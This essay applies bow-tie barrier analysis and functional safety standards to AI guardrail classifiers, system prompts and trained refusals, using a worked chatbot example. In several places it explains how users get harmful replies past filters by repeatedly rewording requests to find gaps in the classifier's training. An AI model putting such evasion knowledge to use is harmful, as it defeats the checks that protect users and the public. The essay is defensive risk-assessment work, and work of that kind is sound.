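# Machine learning classifiers and guardrails as barriers in bow-tie analysis

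## Bow ties, barriers and learned filters: what the reader needs first

Bow-tie analysis is a risk assessment method that shows in a single diagram how an accident could start, what harm could follow, and what stands in the way. Causes on the left lead to a single event in the middle, and outcomes fan out to the right, forming the bow-tie shape that gives the method its name. Oil, gas and chemical companies made it common for assessing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Aviation, rail, mining and healthcare have since adopted it.

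Developers of AI systems commonly add guardrails to chatbots and image generators. These are technical safeguards that check the model's inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are themselves machine learning models, specifically classifiers that have learned from examples to tell harmful content from harmless content. Anyone who draws a bow tie of such a system has to decide whether the classifier counts as a barrier and how much credit to give it, meaning how much risk reduction to attribute to it. The people who wrote the rules for that decision had valves, alarms and control-room operators in mind.

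### The parts of a bow tie

In *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) explain each element of a bow tie using the usual teaching example, a gasoline storage tank. The diagram begins with a hazard, which is something with the potential to do harm. In this example, the hazard is gasoline in an atmospheric storage tank. The analyst gives the substance, scale and setting because a vaguely described hazard makes the rest of the bow tie vague.

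The top event, in the middle of the diagram, is the moment the operators lose control of the hazard. For the tank, that is when gasoline spills over the rim. Manton and colleagues call it the "oh no" moment and point out that there is still time to act. The consequences are shown to the right of the top event. If the vapour ignites, people may die in an explosion; if it does not, the liquid may still reach a river or an aquifer. The analyst describes the worst credible outcome, assuming no barrier exists to make it less severe.

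Threats go on the left. Each must be specific and sufficient to cause the top event by itself if nothing intervenes. For example, a delivery that keeps flowing after the tank is full is a threat, but "the shut-off valve failed" is not, because a broken valve causes no spill when the tank isn't being filled. Fiorentini and Marmo (2018), in *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety*, list confusing barrier failures with threats among the top causes of failed bow ties. An analyst who enters a failed barrier as a threat has assumed the failure and stops asking why it happened.

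Barriers lie on the paths between these elements. A barrier is a complete measure that can by itself stop a threat from causing the top event, or limit the harm afterwards. On the left of the tank's bow tie, a high-level alarm alerts an operator, who closes the inlet. If the level keeps rising, an automatic trip shuts off the flow. On the right, a containment wall around the tank, called a bund, holds the spilled liquid.

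A bow tie also shows degradation factors, which are conditions that weaken or disable a barrier (called "escalation factors" in older diagrams). For example, the alarm may be broken, or the operator may not notice it, may not know how to respond, or may be unfit to respond. The site sets a degradation control against each of these, such as maintaining the alarm or training the operator. These controls appear on side branches off the barrier because none of them can stop an overflow.

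Barriers failed both before and after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005. Manton and colleagues recount that, a few months earlier, technicians had taken a tank's overfill shut-off switch out of service for maintenance and had not returned it correctly, so it no longer worked as a high-level cut-off. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Nobody died, because it was six o'clock on a Sunday morning. Burning gasoline then melted the sealant in the bund walls, and liquid escaped from the site and contaminated a drinking-water aquifer.

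The bow-tie method goes back to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* gives the usual account, that the earliest mention is in ICI course notes presented at the University of Queensland in 1979. In IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, however, an ICI veteran remembers the engineer David Gill presenting the method on an internal course in 1975, and the Queensland staff seem to have received the 1979 notes only in 2007. The method became widely used after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, when Shell developed it and built it into its safety management.

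### Effective, independent, auditable

For a long time each company drew bow ties by its own rules, and the results varied "from excellent to abysmal", according to Manton and colleagues. In 2018 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which belongs to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute (EI), a professional body in London, published common guidance in CCPS's *Bow Ties in Risk Management: A Concept Book for Process Safety*. Its central rule is that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

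An effective prevention barrier can stop the threat completely, while a mitigation barrier, on the right of the bow tie, may only reduce the harm. A barrier is independent if the threat cannot disable it and, in CCPS's definition, no significant common mode of failure can degrade two or more barriers on the same path at the same time. A barrier is auditable if someone can check that it performs as expected. Active barriers, which must respond to something, also need to detect, decide and act, so a sensor without a valve is only part of a barrier.

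A diagram that breaks this rule shows why it is so strict. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper on the book, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) reproduce a drilling contractor's bow tie for keeping control of a well, deliberately printed too small to read. The contractor had included everything connected with the event, which produced 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. Managers who see 52 barriers are likely to conclude that an accident cannot happen, and Johnson and colleagues consider this false sense of security the most serious fault of such diagrams.

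A long list of barriers misleads in two ways. Some entries, such as training, competence and audits, matter to nearly every barrier on a site but cannot stop anything themselves. Others are real measures that fail together, for instance because they share a sensor, and so amount to one barrier. Johnson and colleagues find that between one and five barriers usually remain on each threat path once analysts apply the rule.

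### Putting a number on a barrier

The rule does not specify how often a barrier has to succeed. A bow tie is a qualitative drawing, but simple arithmetic underlies it. A fault tree, the older diagram from which the left half of the bow tie descends, represents a barrier as two conditions that must both occur, a demand on the barrier and the barrier's failure. CCPS notes that the bow tie contains the same logic but does not show it.

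A demand is an occasion on which the barrier has to work. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not do its job on such an occasion. Its inverse is the risk reduction factor:

risk reduction factor = 1 / PFD

A trip that fails on one demand in ten has a PFD of 0.1 and a risk reduction factor of 10. Engineers use these quantities in layer of protection analysis, the subject of CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The analyst takes a single chain from cause to consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each safeguard that qualifies as an "independent protection layer". In an example from the slides of Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), a cause occurs 2.5 times a year. The first layer, with a risk reduction factor of 10, lowers this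 to 0.25 times a year, and the second, with a factor of 100, lowers it to 0.0025, or once in 400 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If every failure of the second layer coincided with a failure of the first, both would fail on one demand in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, and the accident would happen ten times as often as calculated. This is why independence is part of the definition of a barrier.

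By convention, an independent protection layer must reduce risk at least tenfold, which means a PFD of 10% or lower. The method works in rough powers of ten, so the effect of a weaker safeguard is lost in the uncertainty of the other estimates. Such a safeguard may still be worth having, but it doesn't count as a layer. The "safety integrity levels" used to rate automatic shutdown functions start at the same figure. Purdue University gives a PFD of 1% to 10% for level 1, the lowest, and 0.001% to 0.01% for level 4.

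### Why availability makes a fourth criterion

A barrier can satisfy the CCPS/EI rule on paper and still be out of service when it is needed. The overfill shut-off switch on the tank at Buncefield did not work because technicians had not returned it to service correctly. The rule has no separate word for this state, but CCPS and EI address availability elsewhere. Their best grade for a barrier's current condition is "in place, available and effective", and CCPS includes availability in its definition of a performance standard, the written and measurable requirements that a barrier must keep meeting.

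Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, a rule for Norway's petroleum industry, requires barriers that can do their work "at all times" and requires staff to know which barriers are out of action or impaired. The regulator explained the thinking in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), published under its former name, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA). The document distinguishes functionality, the effect a barrier element has on events when present, from integrity, its ability to be in place and intact at all times.

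The arithmetic in layer of protection analysis leads to the same conclusion. A barrier's PFD covers every reason it might not work when needed, including being absent. A trip that is out of service for a tenth of the year, at times unrelated to the demands, has a PFD of at least 0.1, however well it performs the rest of the year.

There is good reason to treat availability as a separate criterion for a learned filter. Software is easy to disable, and the chatbot keeps answering when the filter is off, so the loss isn't visible. Anyone who credits the filter as a barrier therefore needs to check whether it is effective, independent, auditable and available.

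### How a learned filter works

Developers train a guardrail classifier for text on a large collection of examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until it gives high scores to the harmful examples and low scores to the others. Once deployed, the classifier gives each piece of text it receives a score, say between 0 and 1. An input classifier scores the user's message before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it.

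The classifier's score has no effect until the software around it acts on it. The developer chooses a threshold, and when a score reaches it, the software may replace the reply with a refusal or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. This resembles the tank's trip, with its level sensor, set point and valve. But the level sensor measures the quantity that makes the tank dangerous, while a classifier estimates harmfulness from patterns in its training examples and is sometimes wrong even when every component is working properly.

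The classifier can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of demands that it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a disguised request for a poison recipe produces a reply that scores 0.35, while an ordinary answer to a chemistry student scores 0.40. No threshold handles both correctly, since a threshold of 0.5 lets the recipe through and one of 0.3 blocks the student's answer as well. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a classifier that further separates the scores of harmful and harmless texts can reduce both.

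So a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A filter that blocks everything misses nothing.

### A chatbot with one filter

To illustrate these quantities, we can use an invented chatbot that handles 10 million messages a day, 1,000 of which request seriously harmful instructions. The hazard is a publicly available model that can write such instructions. The threat is a user who asks for them, and the top event occurs when the instructions reach that user. An output classifier checks every reply, with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. For simplicity, the example ignores the model's own training to refuse and treats each of the 1,000 requests as a demand on the classifier.

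| Per day | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999,000 | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

Overall accuracy is not useful evidence that the filter works, because only one message in 10,000 is a demand. The filter handles 99.5% of all messages correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The same imbalance affects the choice of threshold. Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point stops ten more harmful replies a day, while raising the false alarm rate by a tenth of a point blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. Even at the present setting, only about one flag in 54 marks a real demand.

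If the filter is always running and blocks whatever it flags, its PFD is 0.05 and its risk reduction factor is 20. That exceeds the tenfold convention but still leaves 50 top events a day. HSE, the British safety regulator, uses PFD for low-demand systems, such as the one in the calculation with two protection layers, which began with 2.5 demands a year. For systems under high or continuous demand, HSE counts failures per hour, and by that measure the chatbot's filter fails about twice an hour.

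The 5% is also hard to read as a PFD because a PFD expresses a barrier's reliability, which Manton and colleagues distinguish from its adequacy. Their example of limited adequacy is a water curtain against ammonia that might cover only half of the possible wind directions. A classifier that misses one demand in twenty is usually more like this curtain than like an unreliable valve that sticks on one demand in twenty, because the same text generally gets the same score each time and the misses are concentrated in phrasings and subjects that its training covered badly. Unlike the wind, a user who wants the instructions can search for these gaps by rewording the request until a reply gets through. Once others copy the wording, the share of demands that the filter misses may climb well above the 5% that its developer measured.

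## Deciding what kind of barrier a safeguard is

An analyst has to establish what a safeguard is, and what it does on the path in question, before asking how often it fails. For example, two developers could run the same classifier with the same 5% miss rate. One might have the software withhold every reply that the classifier flags, while the other only writes the scores to a log. The log doesn't stop any replies, so there is no risk reduction to quantify.

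### Detect, decide, act

The analyst starts by naming what detects the problem, what decides on the response and what acts. Johnson and colleagues use this test to catch the common mistake of listing one piece of equipment, such as a fire pump or an emergency shutdown valve, as a barrier on its own. The valve does nothing until a sensor detects a rise in pressure and a logic controller decides to close the valve. A person can also do the detecting, deciding or acting.

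In the invented chatbot, the classifier detects, the threshold decides and the blocking software acts, so together they form a complete barrier. A classifier that only scores or logs is a barrier element, like an alarm that nobody responds to. Wolters Kluwer's *Play by the rules* (2022), a worked example for users of bow-tie software, starts with a storage tank diagram that lists "High level alarm" as a barrier, then corrects it by adding the operator's response.

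Under the same guide, the analyst checks whether a doubtful entry can stop the threat from causing the top event on its own and, if not, whether it belongs with other entries on the same path. The analyst deletes an entry that fails both tests and groups related entries until the group can stop the threat. In the tank example, a trip system, the periodic inspection of its valve and the overhaul of that valve become one barrier. Johnson and colleagues would treat the inspection and the overhaul as degradation controls. Either way, the path has one barrier instead of three, and the same applies to a chatbot diagram that lists "harm classifier", "refusal message" and "quarterly retraining".

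*Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a review of how different industries use the term, describes Hale and colleagues' version of the test, which adds a first step, specifying what the barrier should respond to. For a tank, that is a level in metres, but a classifier's specification is spread across a labelling guide and thousands of individual labels, and the analyst may assume a different one from the developer's. If the labellers only marked weapons instructions as harmful, the filter has no specification for advice on self-harm, and a bow-tie that shows it on the self-harm path includes a barrier that doesn't exist there.

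A barrier that has all its parts can also fail by acting too late. Sklet measures response time from the deviation that should trigger the barrier until the barrier has completed its function. Many chatbots display a reply word by word while the model is still writing it. If the software scores only the finished reply, the user may have read the instructions before the refusal replaces them.

The test does not apply to passive barriers. The bund around the tank holds liquid without detecting anything or needing anyone to switch it on. Very few safeguards around AI models are passive.

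### The job and the thing that does it

Much of the vocabulary for sorting barriers comes from Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human-machine interaction. His *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) sets out a method of barrier analysis for accident investigators and safety managers. According to Sklet, Hollnagel observed in 1999 that people who say "barrier" in everyday speech mostly mean a barrier function, which is the job of preventing or limiting an accident. A barrier system is whatever performs that job.

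Sklet recommends naming a barrier's function with a verb and a noun, such as "close flow". For the chatbot, this would be "withhold instructions". A classifier, a list of banned words or a person who reads every reply before release could each perform that function. They have quite different weaknesses, but a box labelled "content moderation" could stand for any of them. Naming the function also helps to identify measures that don't perform it. Sklet uses "barrier function" only where there is a direct and significant effect on the accident, and classes anything that works only indirectly as a risk influencing factor, such as the competence of a person who checks someone else's work or the testing of gas detectors. Retraining a classifier is also a risk influencing factor.

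A safeguard's function depends on which event the analyst chooses as the top event. Sklet gives the example of an automatic shutdown that protects process equipment against overpressure. The shutdown is preventive if the top event is a gas release, but protective if the top event is the overpressure, which has already begun when the shutdown operates.

The chatbot's top event occurs when the instructions reach the user, so its output filter is a prevention barrier. If another analyst defined the top event as the model writing the instructions, the same filter would be a mitigation barrier on the right of the diagram. It would then meet an easier standard, because it would only have to reduce the harm. An analyst should therefore settle the top event before classifying any safeguards, and a reviewer should be suspicious if the top event has changed since the last version.

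### Four types of barrier system

Hollnagel sorted barrier systems by their nature, and Sklet summarises the four types.

- A physical (or material) barrier makes an action or event physically impossible or stops it in its course, as a wall or a railing does.
- A functional barrier sets a precondition that the system or the user must actually meet before anything further can happen. An interlock is the standard case, and the condition can be logical or a matter of time.
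- A symbolic barrier, such as a sign or a signal, marks a limit that someone has to interpret and may disregard.
- An incorporeal barrier has no presence in the situation at all. It consists of rules or guidelines and works only through what the user knows.

The following table sorts common AI safeguards into these types. The last column refers to the chatbot's threat, a user who asks for seriously harmful instructions.

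| Safeguard | Type of system | What detects, decides and acts | Place on the chatbot's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Physical if no link exists; functional if a firewall blocks the traffic | Nothing needs to, if there is no link; otherwise the firewall | None, since the public must be able to reach the chatbot |
| Blocking classifier | Functional | Classifier, threshold, blocking software | Candidate barrier |
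| Rate limit | Functional, based on time | Request counter, limit, software that turns requests away | Degradation control |
| Warning message | Symbolic | The user | No credit |
| Usage policy | Incorporeal | The user | No credit |
| System prompt | Symbolic | The model | No credit separate from the model's own refusals |

Network isolation shows how much a barrier's effectiveness depends on the path it is meant to block. It may be the best barrier available against an AI agent that could tamper with other computers, but it is useless against a member of the public who asks a question. The term also covers both unplugging a cable, which leaves nothing to misconfigure, and using a firewall, where one wrong rule can reopen a connection that everyone believes is closed.

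The blocking classifier counts as functional because a reply can pass only if its score is below the threshold. But the score is an estimate, and a harmful reply can score low. "Functional" describes only the blocking mechanism, so an analyst who reads it as "reliable" has overlooked possible errors in the score.

A rate limit passes the detect, decide, act test but isn't a barrier on this path, because it only caps how many requests a user can send in an hour, and the first request may succeed. It does slow down a user who keeps rewording a request to find a gap in the classifier. That search is a degradation factor, so the rate limit goes on the side branch as a control against it. The same rate limit could be a barrier on another path, such as one where the threat is a flood of automated messages.

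Symbolic safeguards can be part of a good barrier. The tank's high-level alarm is a symbolic signal, and it forms a good barrier together with an operator who understands it, wants to prevent an overflow and closes the inlet. A warning message on the chatbot, however, is shown to the person who poses the threat, and someone determined to get the instructions can click it away. The warning might help against a different threat, such as a curious user who doesn't realise that two household products react dangerously, because that user would be willing to heed it.

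The usage policy is weaker still, because the user may never have read it. Safety specialists disagree about whether measures like this count as barriers. *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, a 2022 literature review, reports Harms-Ringdahl's view that regulations, procedures and training do not. If the developer closes the accounts of users who break the policy, the closure is a functional barrier against their next request. That barrier has its own detector and delay, and the policy serves as its specification.

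Wolters Kluwer's *Barrier types* recommends a mix of barrier types because different types are less likely to fail in the same way and can make up for each other's weaknesses. If all of a chatbot's safeguards are software that reads text, it has little of this variety, even if its bow-tie diagram shows many barriers.

### Criteria for judging the system

Once the analyst knows the type of barrier, they can assess how good a particular system is. Sklet reproduces two sets of criteria from Hollnagel. One, from 1995, covers how well the barrier achieves its purpose, the resources needed to install and maintain it, its robustness, the delay before it is in place, its suitability for safety-critical tasks, its availability, how easy it is to evaluate, and its dependence on people.

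Achieving the purpose corresponds to effectiveness in the CCPS/EI rule, and ease of evaluation corresponds to auditability. The rule has no counterpart for availability, cost or delay. Cost and delay probably explain much about which safeguards developers choose. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes, while collecting examples for a new classifier, training it and connecting it to software that blocks replies takes much longer. The quickest response after an incident therefore tends to be symbolic, so an investigator who finds many late additions in a diagram should check what type they are.

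Hollnagel's 2004 book sets stricter requirements, which build on earlier work by Taylor. Changes to the main system must not exceed the barrier's capacity. A developer could exceed a filter's capacity by installing a new model that writes fluently in languages absent from the classifier's training data. Active barriers must be fail-safe and must either test themselves or be tested regularly. A single cause must not affect two barriers.

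Hollnagel's table also includes "specificity", which means that activating the barrier must not lead to other accidents. The CCPS/EI rule has no equivalent. The chatbot's filter blocks 49,995 harmless exchanges a day. Most of these blocks are only a nuisance, but one might affect a parent whose child has just swallowed drain cleaner, if the filter mistakes the parent's question for an interest in poisons. An analyst who looks only at the threat path will miss this harm because it belongs to a different bow tie.

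### Is a trained refusal a barrier?

Developers train most chatbots to decline harmful requests, but the example has so far left this training out. One can easily argue that such a refusal is a barrier, because the model recognises the request and declines it, so no instructions appear. Schupp, whose scheme Sklet describes, calls safeguards of this kind inherent barriers and distinguishes them from add-on barriers, such as sprinklers. A designer creates an inherent barrier by changing a parameter of the design, for example by thickening a vessel wall or reducing the inventory of the dangerous substance.

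The comparison with the vessel fails, though, because a vessel's wall is separate from the liquid behind it, whereas the same parameters produce both a model's refusals and the instructions. The developer cannot replace the refusal without altering the model, and a model that has just refused to give the instructions may give them when the request is reworded. The training also has not reduced the inventory, because the model can still write everything it could before. Keeping the relevant texts out of the training data would come closer to reducing it.

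It is better to treat the refusal as a property of the hazard source. The rule that a threat must be sufficient by itself supports this, since a request that the model would refuse is not sufficient. The threat becomes "a user words a request so that the model answers it", and the refusals appear as fewer demands on the filter.

Suppose, for this comparison only, that the model refuses 900 of the 1,000 daily requests for harmful instructions. The filter then faces 100 demands, and at a 5% miss rate it lets 5 through. An analyst who instead draws the refusal as a barrier with a PFD of 0.1 gets the same answer:

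1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 top events a day

The danger is doing both. If one team measures demands on the finished model and reports 100, and another team puts the refusal on the diagram with its PFD of 0.1, the calculation gives 0.5 top events a day, a tenth of the proper figure. This mistake is easy to make when the developer of the model and the operator of the chatbot are different companies. (Even the figure of 5 assumes that the filter does as well on requests that got past the model as on all the others, which is doubtful.)

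If the analyst treats refusals as part of the source, the diagram no longer shows them or the things that weaken them, such as further training by a customer on its own examples. The analyst has to record these with the threat, or nobody will notice when the number of demands goes up.

### Is a system prompt functional or symbolic?

A system prompt consists of instructions that the developer places before the user's messages, such as "never explain how to make a weapon". It is arguably a functional barrier because the software inserts it into every conversation, the user cannot ordinarily delete it, and it influences each word of the reply.

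The sentence in the prompt fits Sklet's description of a symbolic barrier, because it marks a limit and depends on something else to interpret it. His summary calls for an "intelligent" agent of some kind (the quotation marks are his), and a language model fits that description regardless of how intelligent it is. The prompt isn't a functional barrier, which would set a condition that must be met before anything further can happen. If the model produces the forbidden instructions anyway, nothing in the prompt stops them from reaching the user. The prompt isn't incorporeal either, because its text is present in every conversation. A rule that the model has only absorbed in training is closer to that type.

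Some system prompts accompany real functional barriers. A developer may write that the model must not send emails and also withhold the software connection it needs to send them. The missing connection is the barrier. The instruction is only there to inform the model of the restriction, and the model still couldn't send emails if the instruction were deleted.

A safety system prompt does not earn credit as a separate barrier because it has no detector, decision or action of its own. The model supplies all three, as it does for trained refusal. An analyst who lists "refusal training" and "safety system prompt" as two barriers has counted one model twice, and a model that guards itself can fail as both the guard and the guarded system at once. The analyst should account for the prompt's effect by counting demands with the prompt in place.

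### Equinor's three roles for AI

The process industries have begun to face the same question as companies add AI to plants that already have barriers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) propose a scheme based on the bow tie of their employer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor. In Equinor's bow tie, a barrier typically combines technical elements (engineered systems) with operational elements (safety-critical tasks that people perform).

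They give AI three roles. It can be a technical barrier element, such as an application that shuts down equipment as an accident develops. It can be a performance shaping factor for technical elements, such as an application that monitors data from across a facility for signs that a barrier is losing its integrity. Or it can be a performance shaping factor for operational elements, such as an application that helps control-room operators work out what is wrong when hundreds of alarms sound at once.

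Most of this applies to the chatbot. The blocking classifier is a technical element. A program that monitors the classifier's daily flag count and reports a sudden fall is a performance shaping factor, or a degradation control in CCPS/EI terms. This program gets no credit of its own.

The scheme's strength is that it ties each application to a particular installation and job. Ringstad and colleagues criticize many AI risk assessments for either testing the model in isolation, under laboratory-like conditions, or using checklists too long to follow. They also list ways in which AI can weaken a barrier. One is that plants produce plenty of data on normal operation but very little on accidents, so a learned detector has the least training data on the events it is meant to catch. Others involve people, such as operators who rely on the system too much or lose the skills it has taken over. Ringstad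 and colleagues offer a framework without a trial on a real facility or numerical results, and they say that practical tools and methods still need work.

### The trouble with "guardrail"

A literal guardrail is a physical, passive barrier. According to Sklet, Hollnagel lists railings as an example of this type. A guardrail stands in the same place for every car and doesn't have to tell careless drivers from careful ones, whereas a learned filter has to make that kind of distinction for each message. Calling the filter a guardrail gives it the reputation of a different type of barrier.

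According to the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces the study *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, the university's researchers ask whether the idea of guardrails is over-simplistic. They look to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI, especially general-purpose models. Safety engineers already use a hierarchy of risk controls, which ranks measures by how directly they deal with the hazard. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by designs that make it less dangerous, then added protective devices, and finally warnings and procedures. An engineer who chooses a lower-ranked measure should be able to explain why a higher-ranked one was impracticable.

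For the chatbot, the top of the hierarchy would be a model that never learned to write the instructions, or a decision not to offer it to the public. The output filter is an added device. The warning message and usage policy are at the bottom. "Guardrail" can mean nearly any of these, so a developer who reports having "several guardrails" may have none that would stop a reply.

Others have criticized the word "guardrail" for different reasons. In *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), staff at the digital agency dxw debated whether it helps clients understand safety or gives them false security. The argument against it was that a damaged roadside barrier usually shows where it failed. The implied contrast with a filter is fair, because a message the filter misses leaves no visible damage. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) note that the term has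 spread from technology to government regulation, and they argue for rules that make companies manage their own AI risks, which they compare to a leash. Their argument has little bearing on whether a given filter is a barrier, but the term's spread is one more reason to keep it out of a bow tie.

### When the schemes disagree

The schemes give conflicting impressions of the same safeguard, mostly because people use them to answer different questions. Refusal training is the clearest example. In a hierarchy of risk controls, it looks like a design change, which ranks well above an added filter. In Hollnagel's classification, it resembles an incorporeal barrier, which depends entirely on the person who knows the rule. On the bow tie, it is part of the source. Its high rank in the hierarchy is a reason to prefer good refusal training to a warning message, but any figure for risk reduction has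 to come from counting how many harmful requests the model answers.

The term "barrier element" causes a subtler problem because papers use it differently. Johnson and colleagues use it for parts such as a detector, a logic controller and a valve, which earn credit only together. Ringstad and colleagues use it for an application that shuts down equipment, which may well detect, decide and act by itself. A reader who confuses the two usages could deny credit to a complete barrier or, more dangerously, give credit to a lone classifier because an "AI barrier element" received credit in another diagram. Analysts can avoid both errors by ignoring the label and again identifying what detects, what decides and what acts.

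The schemes also don't make clear how to categorise a classifier that passes messages to a human reviewer. It could be the detecting part of a barrier, or a performance shaping factor that helps the reviewer do a safety-critical task. The analyst can decide by asking whether the barrier would still work without the classifier. If the reviewer reads every reply and the classifier only highlights suspicious passages, the barrier would still work, so the classifier is a performance shaping factor and the reviewer's performance needs to be measured separately. If the reviewer sees only what the classifier flags, the reviewer would have nothing to review without it, so the classifier is the barrier's detector. The reviewer then never sees the 50 harmful replies the classifier misses each day, so the whole barrier's PFD cannot be lower than 0.05.

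## What safety standards and regulators allow

The chatbot's blocking classifier passes the detect, decide, act test, so it is a candidate barrier. If it protected a chemical plant or a machine, its developer would also have to meet functional safety standards, the rules for electronic and software systems that people rely on to prevent injury. These standards detail what a developer must prove about a safety function, though they weren't written for chatbots. Their committees have spent several years working out how far a machine-learned component can comply.

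### What a safety integrity level covers

The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and many industries have their own versions. The standard covers safety functions, each of which brings equipment to a safe state in response to a particular hazardous event. Slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) show that such a function is usually divided into input elements, a logic solver and final elements, which correspond to detect, decide and act. Engineers use a hazard and risk analysis to determine the safety integrity level (SIL) that the function must reach.

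Each level requires more than meeting a range of failure probabilities. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or a circuit board fails at random, but a software fault produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, explain that safety engineers therefore don't calculate a probability of software failure. They follow strict rules for specifying, designing and verifying the software, then treat the remaining chance of a fault as negligible compared with the chance of a hardware fault. Markussen and colleagues admit that this simplification is open to criticism, but nobody has a better method.

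The chatbot's filter does not qualify for SIL 1, although its PFD of 0.05 is within the SIL 1 range of 0.01 to 0.1. Its developer trained it on examples instead of building it by the prescribed methods. That range also applies only to low-demand systems, and the filter operates in high-demand mode. In that mode, even a SIL 1 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the filter fails about twice an hour. An analyst can write the measured risk reduction factor of 20 on a bow tie but should not label the filter "SIL 1".

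### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The software part of the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, includes AI in a table of design techniques. The chip maker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual summary, which is that the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers can still use AI above SIL 1, but they have to justify it and get the safety assessor's agreement.

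This entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it is listed among techniques for coping with faults in running software, such as error-detecting codes. Its subject is therefore narrower than machine learning as a whole, although engineers often quote it as a verdict on the whole field. It offers little guidance on a classifier that performs the safety function itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, gives the entry's title and notes that the entry is under review. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

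The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than that one line. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, points out that developers build AI by methods very different from those in the safety standards, so they need other arguments to show that it is safe. An annex to TR 5469 goes through each of the standard's tables of techniques. Many of the techniques also work for AI, including black-box testing and the control of software versions. Coding standards suit the software libraries that run a model, but are very difficult to apply to the model itself.

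Tracing each safety requirement through to the design is another problem. The annex's example is a system that must detect all pedestrians on the road, which requires defining every case, including a person in a wheelchair. The category "seriously harmful instructions" is even harder to define completely.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. It gives an example classification scheme with two axes. The first axis is how the system uses AI. The chatbot examples in the table are not from TR 5469.

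| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The blocking classifier |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions, as with diagnostics | A learned monitor that reports a fall in the number of flags |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A model that drafts blocking rules, which ordinary software then applies |
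| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function cannot decide automatically | A model that drafts the rules for a monitor that only alerts staff |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The main model's trained refusals |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | An isolated model that suggests titles for saved chats |

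The refusals fit level C because they change the number of demands on the filter, which the document gives as an example of an indirect effect. But level C is for AI whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If an operator accepts the risk only because refusals reduce 1,000 daily demands to 100, the refusals arguably no longer belong in level C, and the operator has to justify relying on them.

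The second axis is how far a developer can meet the standards. Class I covers AI that existing functional safety standards can handle. In class II, those standards are not enough, but the developer can identify additional methods that establish the necessary safety properties. In class III, nobody knows of such methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the libraries under a neural network may be class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

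At level D, existing standards suffice for every class. At the other levels, they suffice for class I, but class II needs additional requirements, and there is no known way to reduce risk enough for class III. Learning must also stop before the system goes into service, except at level D.

The chatbot's classifier is at level A1, so its class matters a great deal. To claim class II, the developer would have to list the properties the classifier needs and the methods that demonstrate them. Those properties would have to include resistance to deliberate rewording, and it is hard to name a method that demonstrates this for free text in any language. Until someone names one, class III is the safer assumption.

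### The next edition and TS 22440

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes to define its scope. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of Part 1, under which the standard applies directly to class I software but applies to class II only together with additional requirements in a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That scope mentions class III only in a note that developers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, also published by BSI, mentions classes II and III but doesn't make clear whether they are covered.

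The IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

TS 22440, which will succeed TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. According to BSI, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC added Part 1, on requirements, to its work programme in May 2024 under the title *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, on examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is complete, a developer with a class II component has to agree the additional requirements with an assessor case by case.

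### "Self-evolving" safety components in machinery

The European Union regulates machinery more directly. Its new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. A summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess before sale. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The law thus permits such components, but their makers can't certify them alone.

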